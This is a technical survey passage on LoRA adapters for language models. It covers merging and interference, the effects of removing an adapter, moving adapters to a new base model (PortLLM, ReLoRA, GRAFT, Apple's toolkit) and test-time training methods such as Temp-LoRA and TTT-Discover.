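As before, the scaled B matrices are placed side by side and the A matrices are stacked, so the combined adapter has rank at most r₁ + … + rₙ. Summing all 48 adapters in the LoRAWeaver library would give an adapter of rank up to 288.

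Two adapters from the earlier batching example can be combined into one. The first has A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and s = 2, and the second has A = (1, 1), B = (0, 1) and s = 1. For the input (3, 1), they add (4, 8) and (0, 4), for a total of (4, 12). The combined adapter has a left factor with columns (2, 4) and (0, 1) and a right factor with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). It reduces the input to (2, 4) and then produces 2 × (2, 4) + 4 × (0, 1) = (4, 12), the same total as the separate adapters.

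Adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplying the two sums, gives the wrong result. In this example the sums are (2, 5) and (2, 0), and the output is (12, 30). The error comes from cross terms such as B₁A₂, which connect one adapter's inputs to another's outputs and were never trained. With n adapters there are n(n − 1) cross terms, or 240 for 16 adapters.

It isn't clear how much harm the cross terms do. *LoRI* (2025) reports that concatenating factors reduces interference better than summing them. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) put the loss from cross terms at about ten points on the eight image tasks studied in *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025). They found almost no loss in their own experiments, with one adapter trained for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The merge function they used from Hugging Face's PEFT library includes the cross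 terms, so a record of a combined adapter should include the formula used to produce it.

Scaling mistakes can be worse. When merging n adapters, an early version of Pulici and colleagues' code multiplied both factors of each adapter by 1/n, which weakened the adapter to 1/n² of its trained strength instead of 1/n. The combined adapter's score, relative to each article's own adapter, fell smoothly from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32. They first thought this decline was a natural result of merging, but it disappeared when they corrected the scale.

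### Why adding weights doesn't add behaviours

The concatenation identity is exact for one matrix, but a model has many layers with nonlinear functions between them. Two tiny models show the problems this can cause.

The first model takes an input of 1 and passes it through two layers, each of which multiplies by 1. Adapter P adds 1 to the first layer's multiplier, and adapter Q adds 1 to the second layer's. The second model takes an input x of 0 and has one layer, which outputs x − 3 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here P and Q each add 2 to x.

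| Adapters attached | Output of the two-layer model | Output of the nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| P | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Q | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 |
| P and Q | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |

In the two-layer model, P adds 1 when it is alone but 2 when Q is also attached. Removing P therefore halves Q's effect, even though Q itself is unchanged. In the nonlinear model, each adapter has no effect when tested alone, but together they switch on an output. Real adapters could combine in the same way to produce a harmful behaviour that neither produces alone.

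### Stacks in which later adapters depend on earlier ones

Adapters also differ in what was attached during their training. A trainer can train each adapter on the bare base, so that none depends on the others. Or the trainer can leave the earlier adapters on while training the next, which makes a dependent stack. *Elytra* (2025), which uses adapters to protect image models against attacks, follows the second approach. It trains adapter number t to reduce the loss of

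W + Δ₁ + … + Δₜ₋₁ + Δₜ

where only Δₜ can change. The new adapter can correct its predecessors' mistakes, and *Elytra* presents this as a simple way to avoid forgetting.

The drawback appears when someone removes an early adapter. Suppose the right value for some output is 10 and the base gives 4. The first adapter raises it to 12, so the second learns to subtract 2. With both attached, the output is correct. Without the first, the output is 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the base, because the second adapter still corrects for an error that is no longer there.

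Removing the newest adapter is safe because it returns the stack to a state that the trainer could have tested. To remove an older one properly, the operator has to detach and retrain every adapter that was trained after it. An adapter trained on the bare base model doesn't have this problem when it runs alone, but its behaviour in combination with others is still untested.

A warm start also makes a new adapter depend on an older one. COLA, for example, can start a new adapter from the stored adapter that best fits the new task. In one of Mandivarapu's tests, starting from a model trained on an earlier task raised accuracy on the next task from 77.7% to 95.0%. If the earlier adapter contained a customer's data, deleting its file wouldn't remove whatever the new adapter inherited. A parent field in each adapter's manifest would at least show which adapters were started from the deleted one.

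### O-LoRA and orthogonal updates

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce interference by keeping the adapters' directions apart. Their method, O-LoRA, freezes the earlier adapters and adds a penalty to the training loss of each new one. As *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes it, the target is

BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 for every earlier adapter i.

Every column of the new B is then at right angles to every column of the old B matrices, so the adapters change a layer's output in separate directions.

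The penalty raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% on the 15-task sequence and from 66.4% to 75.8% on a shorter one. Training on all 15 tasks together still did better than O-LoRA, at 76.5%. The penalty also reduced the loss of general knowledge. An instruction-trained LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. After training on the shorter sequence, it scored 33.6% with the penalty and 28.6% without it.

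Even perfectly orthogonal adapters can interfere with each other. Orthogonality restricts B but not A, so a new adapter can still respond to inputs from old tasks and change the layer's output for them. Later layers then mix the separate directions. In the nonlinear example, P and Q could each write their 2 to a different coordinate, which would make their outputs orthogonal. If the next layer adds the coordinates and subtracts 3, the two adapters together still activate an output that neither activates alone.

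Matrix size also limits the number of adapters that can be orthogonal to one another, to at most 256 rank-16 adapters for a matrix with 4,096 outputs. Wang and colleagues haven't tested hundreds of tasks, and their penalty encourages orthogonality without guaranteeing it. They suggest merging finished adapters into the base model to save memory, but those adapters could then no longer be removed cleanly.

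Researchers disagree on how much orthogonality matters. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* calls it decisive, because accuracy after merging fell sharply when adapters overlapped more. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced strict orthogonality when combining adapters, such as one for an object and one for a style. This removed direct interference but didn't keep the concepts separate.

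Pulici and colleagues' adapters were almost orthogonal without any training penalty for overlap, with an average cosine of 0.0066 between updates. Averaging 16 or more of them still lost most of what each had learned about its own article. Some of this loss may be due to dilution, since averaging cut each adapter to at most a sixteenth of its normal strength. On this evidence, overlap does harm, but avoiding it isn't enough to make adapters combine well.

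### What remains after removing an adapter

An operator who deletes an adapter wants to know whether its ability is gone and whether the other abilities still work. Few experiments seem to measure both. Wang and colleagues don't report removing an adapter from their sequence. Several other experiments withhold the relevant adapter to test whether its ability is gone.

In the LoRAWeaver test, withholding the question's own adapter lowered the average score by only about 2.5 points. Related adapters evidently compensated for the missing one. The base model may also have helped, but D Souza and colleagues don't give its score on these tasks. The larger model's score fell from 69 to 57 on reading comprehension that requires common sense, but hardly changed on several other groups of tasks.

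Facts behave differently from skills. Pulici and colleagues tested each article's adapter in two ways. In an open-book test the model had the article in its prompt, and in a fill-in-the-blank test it did not. They then replaced the article's own adapter with other adapters, or with combinations of 16 or more. The figures show how much of the own adapter's improvement over the base remained:

| Adapter used | Open-book | Fill-in-the-blank |
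|---|---|---|
| A random adapter from outside the collection | 82% | 2% |
| A combination that includes the article's own | 87 to 89% | 12 to 16% |
| One adapter trained on all the articles together | 99% | 94% |

The open-book test mostly measured a reading skill that every adapter had learned, so deleting one adapter would barely affect it. The article's facts were mainly in its own adapter. This is encouraging for a company that keeps one adapter per customer and has to delete a customer's data, but the estimates are rough, and the range for the 2% figure runs from −19% to 17%. The base model could already recall about 81% as much as the adapted model, probably because Wikipedia was in its original training data, and deleting an adapter can't remove that knowledge.

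### Recycling public adapters

A library can be built from adapters that other people have published. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each. Their method picks 30 adapters that do well on the examples, then uses the same examples to tune how much each adapter contributes to each matrix.

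| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 46.7% |
| 30 public adapters, simple average | 49.6% |
| 30 public adapters, tuned weights | 65.2% |
| One new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| The new adapter with 30 public ones, tuned weights | 67.5% |
| The new adapter with 30 adapters of random numbers, tuned weights | 67.2% |

Recycling greatly improved on the base model, but training one small adapter on the same examples worked just as well. The strongest evidence against recycling is in the last row, where random numbers helped the new adapter almost as much as 30 real adapters did. Hardly any of the extra gain therefore came from knowledge in the public files. Liu and colleagues think the tuning acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely. This explanation is incomplete, because standard regularisation methods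 such as dropout reached only 65.9%.

Reuse did work when the library held closely related adapters. Liu and colleagues trained their own adapters for all 62 tasks and combined each with the most useful of the others, which worked better than using public adapters. As they excluded more of the best matches, the benefit shrank to about what random numbers gave. A company's own library, with adapters for neighbouring tasks, may therefore be more reusable than a public hub. Aharon and colleagues also found many defective adapters on the public hub, which can make a combined model appear to have forgotten what it learned.

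### Predicting which adapters will combine

Testing how well adapters combine normally requires training all of them fully first. In *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict the outcome from the first 10% of a new adapter's training. They define retention as the share of an adapter's gain that remains after combination. If the base model scores 50, the adapter alone 70 and the combination 64, retention is 14/20, or 70%. Retention can differ between the two adapters in a pair, since a safety adapter may reduce a maths adapter's gain more than the maths adapter reduces the safety adapter's.

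MergeProbe, the predictor from Tang and colleagues, measures how much the adapters' updates, their gradients and the model's internal activations overlap. It then recommends summing the adapters, changing their weights, removing the conflicting parts, or keeping them separate behind a router. With five adapters, average retention was 91.4%, compared with 70.5% for plain averaging. These numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, and Tang and colleagues present them to illustrate the ordering they expect. When MergeProbe had to sum everything, retention fell to 80.3%, below three of the competing methods, so most of its advantage comes from detecting when adapters should not be summed.

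Tang and colleagues also point out that three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe. In the nonlinear example, if the layer subtracts 5 and three adapters each add 2, any pair gives 0, but all three together give 1.

Adapters that score well individually don't necessarily combine well either. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on seven tasks for different lengths of time. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the average accuracy of the separate models rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but accuracy after merging fell by at least 2.4 points with nearly every merging method. In the late steps, the models mostly memorised a few difficult examples, which were then lost in merging. These models were fully fine-tuned, and they found that the damage was greater with LoRA. So a new revision of an adapter that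 scores higher in its own test may make the library worse.

### Auditing the library as a whole

When a system selects or routes among adapters, the rule that chooses among them affects what the model does as much as the adapters' files do, so the rule's revision also needs a digest and an entry in the manifest. The rule includes the router's trained weights in MoLoRA, and the prototypes, the number of adapters kept at each matrix and the sharpness setting in LoRAWeaver. D Souza and colleagues warn that prototypes may reveal something about the training data, so a request to delete a customer's data should cover the customer's prototypes too.

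Adding an adapter can change answers unrelated to it. In the softmax example, the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gave the top adapter a weight of 72%. If a new adapter scores 0.85 at that matrix, it replaces the adapter that scored 0.5 and reduces the top adapter's weight to 51%. The operator therefore has to repeat the old tests after every addition or removal.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as a library grows. A library of n adapters has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten adapters and about 281 trillion for 48. LoRAWeaver uses only three adapters at a time, but there are 17,296 ways to choose three from 48, and it makes a separate choice at each of 64 matrices. In principle this allows about 10²⁷¹ configurations, not counting the different weights.

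An operator can keep testing manageable by restricting which adapters can be combined. If each request uses one adapter, trained on the base model with no other adapter attached, 48 adapters need 48 sets of tests plus a test of the selector. Allowing any pair at fixed weights adds 1,128 sets. An operator that needs freer routing can log the adapters and weights behind each answer and test the most common combinations, but rare ones will still reach users untested.

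## What happens to adapters when the base model is replaced

All the adapters in a library depend on the base model they were trained on, so replacing that base affects all of them at once. Some will still load on the new base but behave differently, and others won't load at all. Training new ones is reliable but slow. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take about 8,000 GPU-hours per base update. Their method for reducing this computation is unrelated to the 2023 pretraining method also called ReLoRA.

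### Why an adapter fits only one base

Training fits the adapter's matrices A and B to the inputs that a layer receives from earlier layers. If those earlier layers change, the adapter receives different inputs for the same text.

The adapter in the 2 by 2 example has A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and s = 2, and it adds (4, 8) to the output for the input (3, 1). Suppose the earlier layers of a new base model represent the same text with the two coordinates swapped, as (1, 3). A then gives −2, and the adapter adds (−4, −8), the opposite of what it learned. The adapter file, including its norm and singular values, hasn't changed, so an auditor who measures only the file can't detect the problem. Real base model updates usually change the representations less drastically, but they affect the adapter's output through the same mechanism.

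What happens in practice depends on how the new base differs from the old one.

If the new base model has the same architecture as the old one, the adapter loads without an error, as in the mix-up between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but it may work less well. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-4B to predict how each of 19 people would tag films, then copied the adapters to a later release with the same architecture. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and results got worse for 18 of the 19 people. Of the answers that had been correct before the change, 23% became wrong.

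If the new base model has a different architecture, the adapter usually can't load, because the new model lacks some of the matrices it modifies. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24. In 18 of those 24, a different kind of attention replaces the query, key and value matrices that the old adapter modifies. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, with different token IDs.

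If the new base is the same model in a different number format, the adapter still fits, and the base differs only by rounding. A plain LoRA adapter moved to a quantized base adds the same delta as before, so the damage is probably small if that base works well without the adapter. Moving an adapter from a quantized base to the original may do more damage, because the adapter can, like a LoftQ adapter, contain corrections that the original model doesn't need. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method could handle changes of format, but they haven't tested this.

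### Retraining, with or without the old labels

Retraining an adapter works for any architecture but needs the new base and the original training data. In Chen and colleagues' film test, the phone's vendor supplies a general tagging adapter for each new base, and retraining starts from that adapter and uses the user's labelled history. On the two Qwen upgrades to a new architecture, the retrained adapters were 2.4 and 2.3 points more accurate than the old personal adapters, while the vendor's adapters alone were 15.4 and 12.1 points less accurate.

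The labels may no longer exist, especially if they are private. Heirloom, Chen and colleagues' system, uses the old model's answers instead:

1. The phone runs the old base and personal adapter on up to 128 stored film descriptions, and saves the probability of each of the 15 tags.
2. It unloads the old base and loads the new one with the vendor's adapter.
3. It trains that adapter to reproduce the saved probabilities, then deletes them.

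Comparing the old and new models' probabilities for tags avoids the problem of their different vocabularies. Across three upgrades to new architectures, the method maintained the old accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining with labels. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the process took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery on a OnePlus 15 phone. If the phone has kept no film descriptions, it can use 512 public or generated ones, though the results are generally worse. Retraining with labels also worked better for writing headlines.

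### Reusing the old delta: PortLLM

The option that takes the least compute is to add the old delta to the new base without training. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PortLLM*, where the new base was Mistral-7B further trained on OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | New base alone | Old adapter, old base | Old adapter, new base | New adapter, new base |
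|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.5 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.1 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 75.1 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 15.2 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 35.0 |

Reusing the old delta worked nearly as well as training a new adapter, and on GSM8K it worked better. On another task, adding it took about 30 seconds of GPU time and 29 gigabytes of memory, while training a new adapter took 41 GPU-hours and 351 gigabytes. Khan and colleagues merge the delta into the new base model, but a server can instead attach the adapter and keep it separable.

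Their explanation for why this works is weak. They show that the norm of the base weights is 79 to 194 times that of the difference between the old adapter and a newly trained one. But adapters are normally small compared with the base weights too, and they still affect accuracy. On WNLI, a test of pronoun understanding, the old adapter raised the new base's accuracy from 58% to 83%. A better test would compare the difference with the size of the adapter.

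The updates were also simulated, most of them with a rank-64 LoRA, although reuse still worked when Khan and colleagues updated all the weights. Chen and colleagues' loss of 7.2 points better indicates how much harm a real release can do. Xu and colleagues also found losses when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, shopping reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. After every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original base, but better than using no adapter. It did best after the last stage, so the number of updates alone doesn't predict the damage.

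### Re-adapting with the change between bases: the 2026 ReLoRA

Xu and colleagues' method needs the old adapter, the weights of both bases and labelled data for the task.

1. Subtract the old base from the new one, and compress the difference to the adapter's rank.
2. Build a starting adapter by adding α times the compressed difference to β times the old delta.
3. Try 20 pairs of α and β on 512 validation examples. Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results to choose each new pair.
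4. Train from the best starting point, with a penalty for moving away from it. Later in training, reduce the penalty to a tenth.

Plain reuse of the old adapter corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1. The best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.7. The new base already contains the difference between the two bases, so a positive α adds part of that difference a second time. The best values of β were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked better as a starting point when amplified.

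These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks:

| Method | Average accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter from scratch | 88.8% | 210 hours |
| Old adapter, then ordinary training | 89.2% | 111 hours |
| ReLoRA | 89.9% | 91 hours |

ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as training from scratch, but about five sixths of the time saved came from starting with the old adapter. The paper also reports an 8.9-fold speedup in reaching a target accuracy on one task. That figure is doubtful because it implies that training from scratch took about 4,255 minutes to reach the target, while the paper gives 2,791 minutes for that entire run.

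The tests may also have been easy. Without an adapter, the models scored about as well as guessing on most of the tasks, so part of what the adapters learned may have been the answer format, which should transfer easily. These updates were also rank-64 LoRAs, whereas a real release can change the weights in thousands of directions, and compressing that change to rank 16 could lose most of it.

### Transfer to a different model: GRAFT

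Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, move adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also handles images. They correct for the change in the adapter's inputs:

1. Run the same 461 texts through both models and record the inputs to the adapted matrices.
2. Use regression to find a matrix T that converts the new model's inputs into approximately the old model's, so that x_old ≈ T x_new.
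3. Attach the old adapter with T in front of A, and train A and B on labelled data for the new task while T stays fixed.
4. Save the product AT as the new A. The result is an ordinary LoRA adapter.

In the example with swapped coordinates, T swaps them back. The new A is (−1, 1), which turns (1, 3) into 2, and the adapter adds (4, 8) again. T depends only on the two models, so one calibration works for every adapter. T corrects only the adapter's input, so training has to correct for any change in how later layers use its output.

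On ten text tasks, GRAFT averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for new adapters trained for the same number of epochs, a gain of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.2). Dinh and colleagues tested the old adapters without T in only one task order, and did not test whether T's contribution was statistically significant. In that order, the old adapters accounted for about 1.0 point of the 1.7-point gain and T for the other 0.7.

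The two models share a tokenizer and have matching language layers, which GRAFT requires. Other methods try to avoid that requirement or the retraining. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aims to transfer adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma without data or training, by aligning the strongest directions of two models' weight matrices. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to the base model's own directions from the start, so it can't be used for ordinary adapters that already exist. Chen and colleagues tried another published weight-mapping method when upgrading from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, but it performed poorly.

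### Apple's adapters for its on-device model

Apple let developers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into version 26 of its operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit contains the model files for a particular range of system versions, and developers have to train a separate adapter with each toolkit. An adapter is about 160 megabytes, so Apple recommends keeping adapters on a server and having each device download the one that matches its model.

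Crosley, who writes a developer blog, quotes Apple's earlier rule: "Each adapter is compatible with a single specific system model version." An app without a compatible adapter gets an error. An error is safer than loading an adapter onto the wrong base without warning, but a feature that relies on the adapter can stop working after a system update. Apple tells developers to evaluate their adapters for each model version, including for safety.

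Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three model versions so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The toolkit page lists one final toolkit, 26.0.0, for all of system 26, even though the model changed at 26.4. It is unclear whether the same adapter works before and after that change.

Apple has no adapter training toolkit for OS 27. When a developer asked for one in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to be Apple staff replied, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer called the toolkit deprecated and recommended Core AI, a newer framework. Developers who relied on an adapter now have to get the same behaviour from prompts and tools, or use a different model. In *Foundation Models updates*, Apple describes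 a way to connect other models to the Foundation Models framework and tells developers to retest their prompts, because the built-in model changes when a user installs the new system.

### Testing and rolling back after a base change

The remedies differ in what an operator has to keep from before the change.

| Remedy | Old adapter needed? | Old base needed? | Task data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
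| Retraining | No | No | Inputs and labels |
| Heirloom | Yes | Yes, to produce answers | Inputs, or substitutes |
| PortLLM | Yes | No | None |
| ReLoRA (2026) | Yes | Yes, to compute the difference | Inputs and labels |
| GRAFT | Yes | Yes, for calibration | Inputs and labels |

The adapter needs new tests after any of these remedies. This is easy to overlook with PortLLM, which leaves the adapter file unchanged, so its digest and signature are still valid. The old test report describes the adapter on a different base, so a report should include the digests of both the adapter and the base. The other remedies produce a new file, which needs its own signature and a record of the adapter it came from. As with a warm start, deleting the old adapter doesn't remove what the new one inherited from it.

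Average accuracy may not show much of what changes when the base model is replaced. *MUSCLE* (2024) uses "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the new one gets 23% of those wrong but answers 8 others correctly. Average accuracy falls by only 3.5 percentage points, even though more than 11 previously correct answers are now wrong. Rerunning the old test cases and checking each result would find them.

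Checks that inspect an adapter's weights also need updating. TRACE, the detector for harmful adapters, compares an adapter with reference adapters trained on the same base, so a new base requires new references. ReLoRA's starting point for the new adapter includes part of the change between the bases, so the adapter's norm reflects that change as well as what the adapter learned from the task.

Rolling back across a base change means restoring the old adapter, the old base, and the old base's tokenizer. If the `support` adapter's revision 6 belongs to the old base and revision 7 to the new one, attaching revision 6 to the new base creates an untested combination. The operator can prevent this by storing each adapter revision with the digest of its base and keeping the old base until a rollback is unlikely. A 30-billion-parameter base takes about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is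 cheap to store on disk but much more expensive to keep in GPU memory for an instant rollback.

An operator who doesn't control the base may not have this choice. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* explains that the older model is available for comparison only as part of the beta program, and tells developers to record its outputs before the change. The advice is about prompts but applies equally to adapters. Saved outputs let a developer check a replacement against the old behaviour.

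## Adapters trained for one task at test time and then discarded

An adapter in a library has to work alongside other adapters, and it can stop working when its owner replaces the base model. A disposable adapter avoids both problems because it exists for only one task. Test-time training means training a model on the very task it is about to answer. With a LoRA adapter, it has five steps:

1. The system receives a task, such as a puzzle with a few solved examples.
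2. It builds training examples from the task itself.
3. It attaches a fresh adapter to the frozen base and trains it briefly.
4. It answers with the adapter attached.
5. It deletes the adapter, so the next task starts from the same base.

Some methods that go by this name change the base weights directly, and others don't have a clear fifth step.

### Puzzles with a few solved examples

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle has two to seven solved examples, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

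Because so few examples make a poor training set, the method generates more from them. Suppose a puzzle has three solved pairs. The software hides the answer to one pair, shows the other two as examples, and trains the model to produce the hidden answer. Doing this for each pair gives three small puzzles, and swapping the order of the two examples gives six. Rotating or flipping every grid in a small puzzle gives another valid puzzle, so adding five such versions of each brings the total to 36. The software also shuffles colours and shifts or enlarges grids, up to a limit of 250 training examples per puzzle.

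Each puzzle gets its own rank-128 LoRA adapter, trained for two passes over these examples. The adapted model then solves several rotated and flipped versions of the real question. The software returns the answers to the original orientation and picks two by vote, since ARC allows two attempts.

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using 80 puzzles and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

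| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the answers to the visible examples | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no examples shown | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other transformations | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper gives the 29 as a count of puzzles in some places and as a percentage in others, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the scores themselves. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and training length on these 80 puzzles, which may inflate the full method's score.

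On all 400 public validation puzzles, test-time training and voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Starting from another team's model gave 53.0%, and adding that team's program-writing system gave about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. These scores are now out of date, and the paper's comparison lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

A separate adapter for each task isn't always best. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, test-time training with ten examples per task raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, but one adapter shared across tasks did better. Training on logic puzzles with five objects, for example, also improved accuracy on puzzles with three. Accuracy fell on some tasks, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%.

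Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one NVIDIA A100, or about seven minutes per puzzle. The system in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) trained a rank-32 adapter for each puzzle on a consumer graphics card, which took 12 or 51 seconds depending on the model. Its settings also list a learning rate for the embeddings. If test-time training also changes the embeddings, deleting the low-rank factors doesn't restore the base model.

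### Temporary memory for a long text

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Wang, DM and Cai (2024), in *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity*, keep the earlier text in an adapter instead. Their method, Temp-LoRA, works in chunks:

1. The model writes or reads 1,024 tokens.
2. The software trains a rank-64 LoRA adapter to produce that chunk from the 1,024 tokens before it.
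3. The model continues with the updated adapter, while the oldest text drops out of its window.
4. At the end of the text, the software destroys the adapter.

Wang and colleagues tested the adapter on 40 long books. For a Llama 2 model with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, it lowered perplexity by 3.4% over the first 100,000 tokens and by 13.2% beyond 500,000. The adapter doesn't help with texts that fit in the window. These were existing books, so the results don't show what happens when a model trains on its own writing, including its mistakes.

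The gains were much larger on web novel translation. The BLEU score rose from 11.5 to 24.7 from English to Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since a translator should render most words the same way each time. The model without an adapter saw only the three most recent passages as examples, so a longer window or a glossary might also have helped it.

Training on a chunk took as little as 1.67 seconds on an NVIDIA A800, compared with 24 seconds to generate the same amount of text. For a book of 500,000 tokens, training would add about 14 minutes. Wang and colleagues also shortened the window of a long-context model from 24,000 tokens to 4,000 and added an adapter. Memory use fell from 38.5 to 18.6 gigabytes, and perplexity improved from 9.81 to 9.48. But the ordinary Llama 2, with its 4,000-token window and no adapter, also scored 9.81, so the longer window had not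 improved average perplexity on these books.

Each update makes the cached keys and values out of date, but reusing them gave a perplexity of 9.33, compared with 9.32 when they were recomputed. The updates within one text are probably too small to change the keys and values much.

Not all later methods for long texts use adapters. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) computes the key-value cache once and then trains only the query matrices on short passages from the text. Reusing the cache throughout saves computation. But the method changes the query matrices themselves, so restoring the base model requires a saved copy of them.

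The choice of training passages also affects accuracy. *EASE-TTT* (2026) points out that a model trained on passages without regard to the question doesn't learn which parts of the text are useful. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which training on random passages lowered accuracy to 38.9%. Its method has the model pick out the relevant passages first.

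*Latent Context Compilation* (2026) argues more broadly that Temp-LoRA and similar methods bias the model by training it on one text, often make it forget how to follow instructions, and need a lot of computation to switch between texts. Keeping an adapter for each document avoids retraining, but the system then has to find the right adapter for each question. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) tests such designs, including the ideal case in which the system always has the right adapter.

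### Reinforcement learning on one hard problem

Some problems have no solved examples, but a program can score any proposed answer. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model by reinforcement learning on a single problem of this kind. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of its 50 steps works as follows:

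1. The software selects eight earlier solutions as starting points. It favours those that led to good results but leaves some chance for neglected ones.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each.
3. A program scores all 512 attempts.
4. The software updates the adapter once, using the scores.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises log E[exp(βR)], where R is the score and a larger β emphasises the best attempts more. Each attempt's weight is exp(βR) divided by the group's average of exp(βR), minus 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 2, the weights are −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, whereas subtracting the average score would give −1, 0 and 1. TTT-Discover's rule pushes the model away from the middling attempt as well as the worst one. The software adjusts β for each starting point, and a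 penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the base.

One test was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in which a suitable step function proves an upper bound on a constant. TTT-Discover lowered the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Sampling 25,600 answers from the model without test-time training also improved on the old bound, giving 0.380906. On another mathematical problem, TTT-Discover fell slightly short of the best known result.

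The adapter contributes only part of the benefit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show this with a task that calls for a fast GPU program:

| Version | Running time of the best program, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Training and reuse of earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Training helped a lot when the model could build on earlier solutions but hardly at all when it started from scratch each time.

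A TTT-Discover run costs about $500 and returns the best solution found. The adapter is only a means of finding that solution, so it can be discarded afterward, but the algorithm doesn't include a deletion step like Temp-LoRA's. *MLS-Bench* (2026) reran the method on a Qwen model with a checkpoint every two epochs, so a 50-epoch run could leave 25 checkpoints.

#### Training a smaller model, or none

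Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, put the rank-32 adapter on a small model that only suggests changes. A larger, frozen model then writes the full solution. On a shape-packing problem, this setup scored 91.89, compared with 84.85 when the small model was also frozen and 41.63 when the small model wrote the solutions itself.

With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model, Jiang and colleagues' run cost about $120 and scored 83.19, while TTT-Discover cost $283 and scored 83.72. Their run cost less because it made 3,840 attempts, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover. Each attempt was more expensive, at about 3 cents compared with about 1 cent, although Jiang and colleagues credit the saving to leaving the large model untrained.

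In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a rank-64 adapter on a model that writes prompts, tools and settings for a frozen model. They keep the adapter across the rounds of one search. They point out that individual changes learned in weights are hard to isolate, whereas anyone can read the prompts and tools or use them with a different model.

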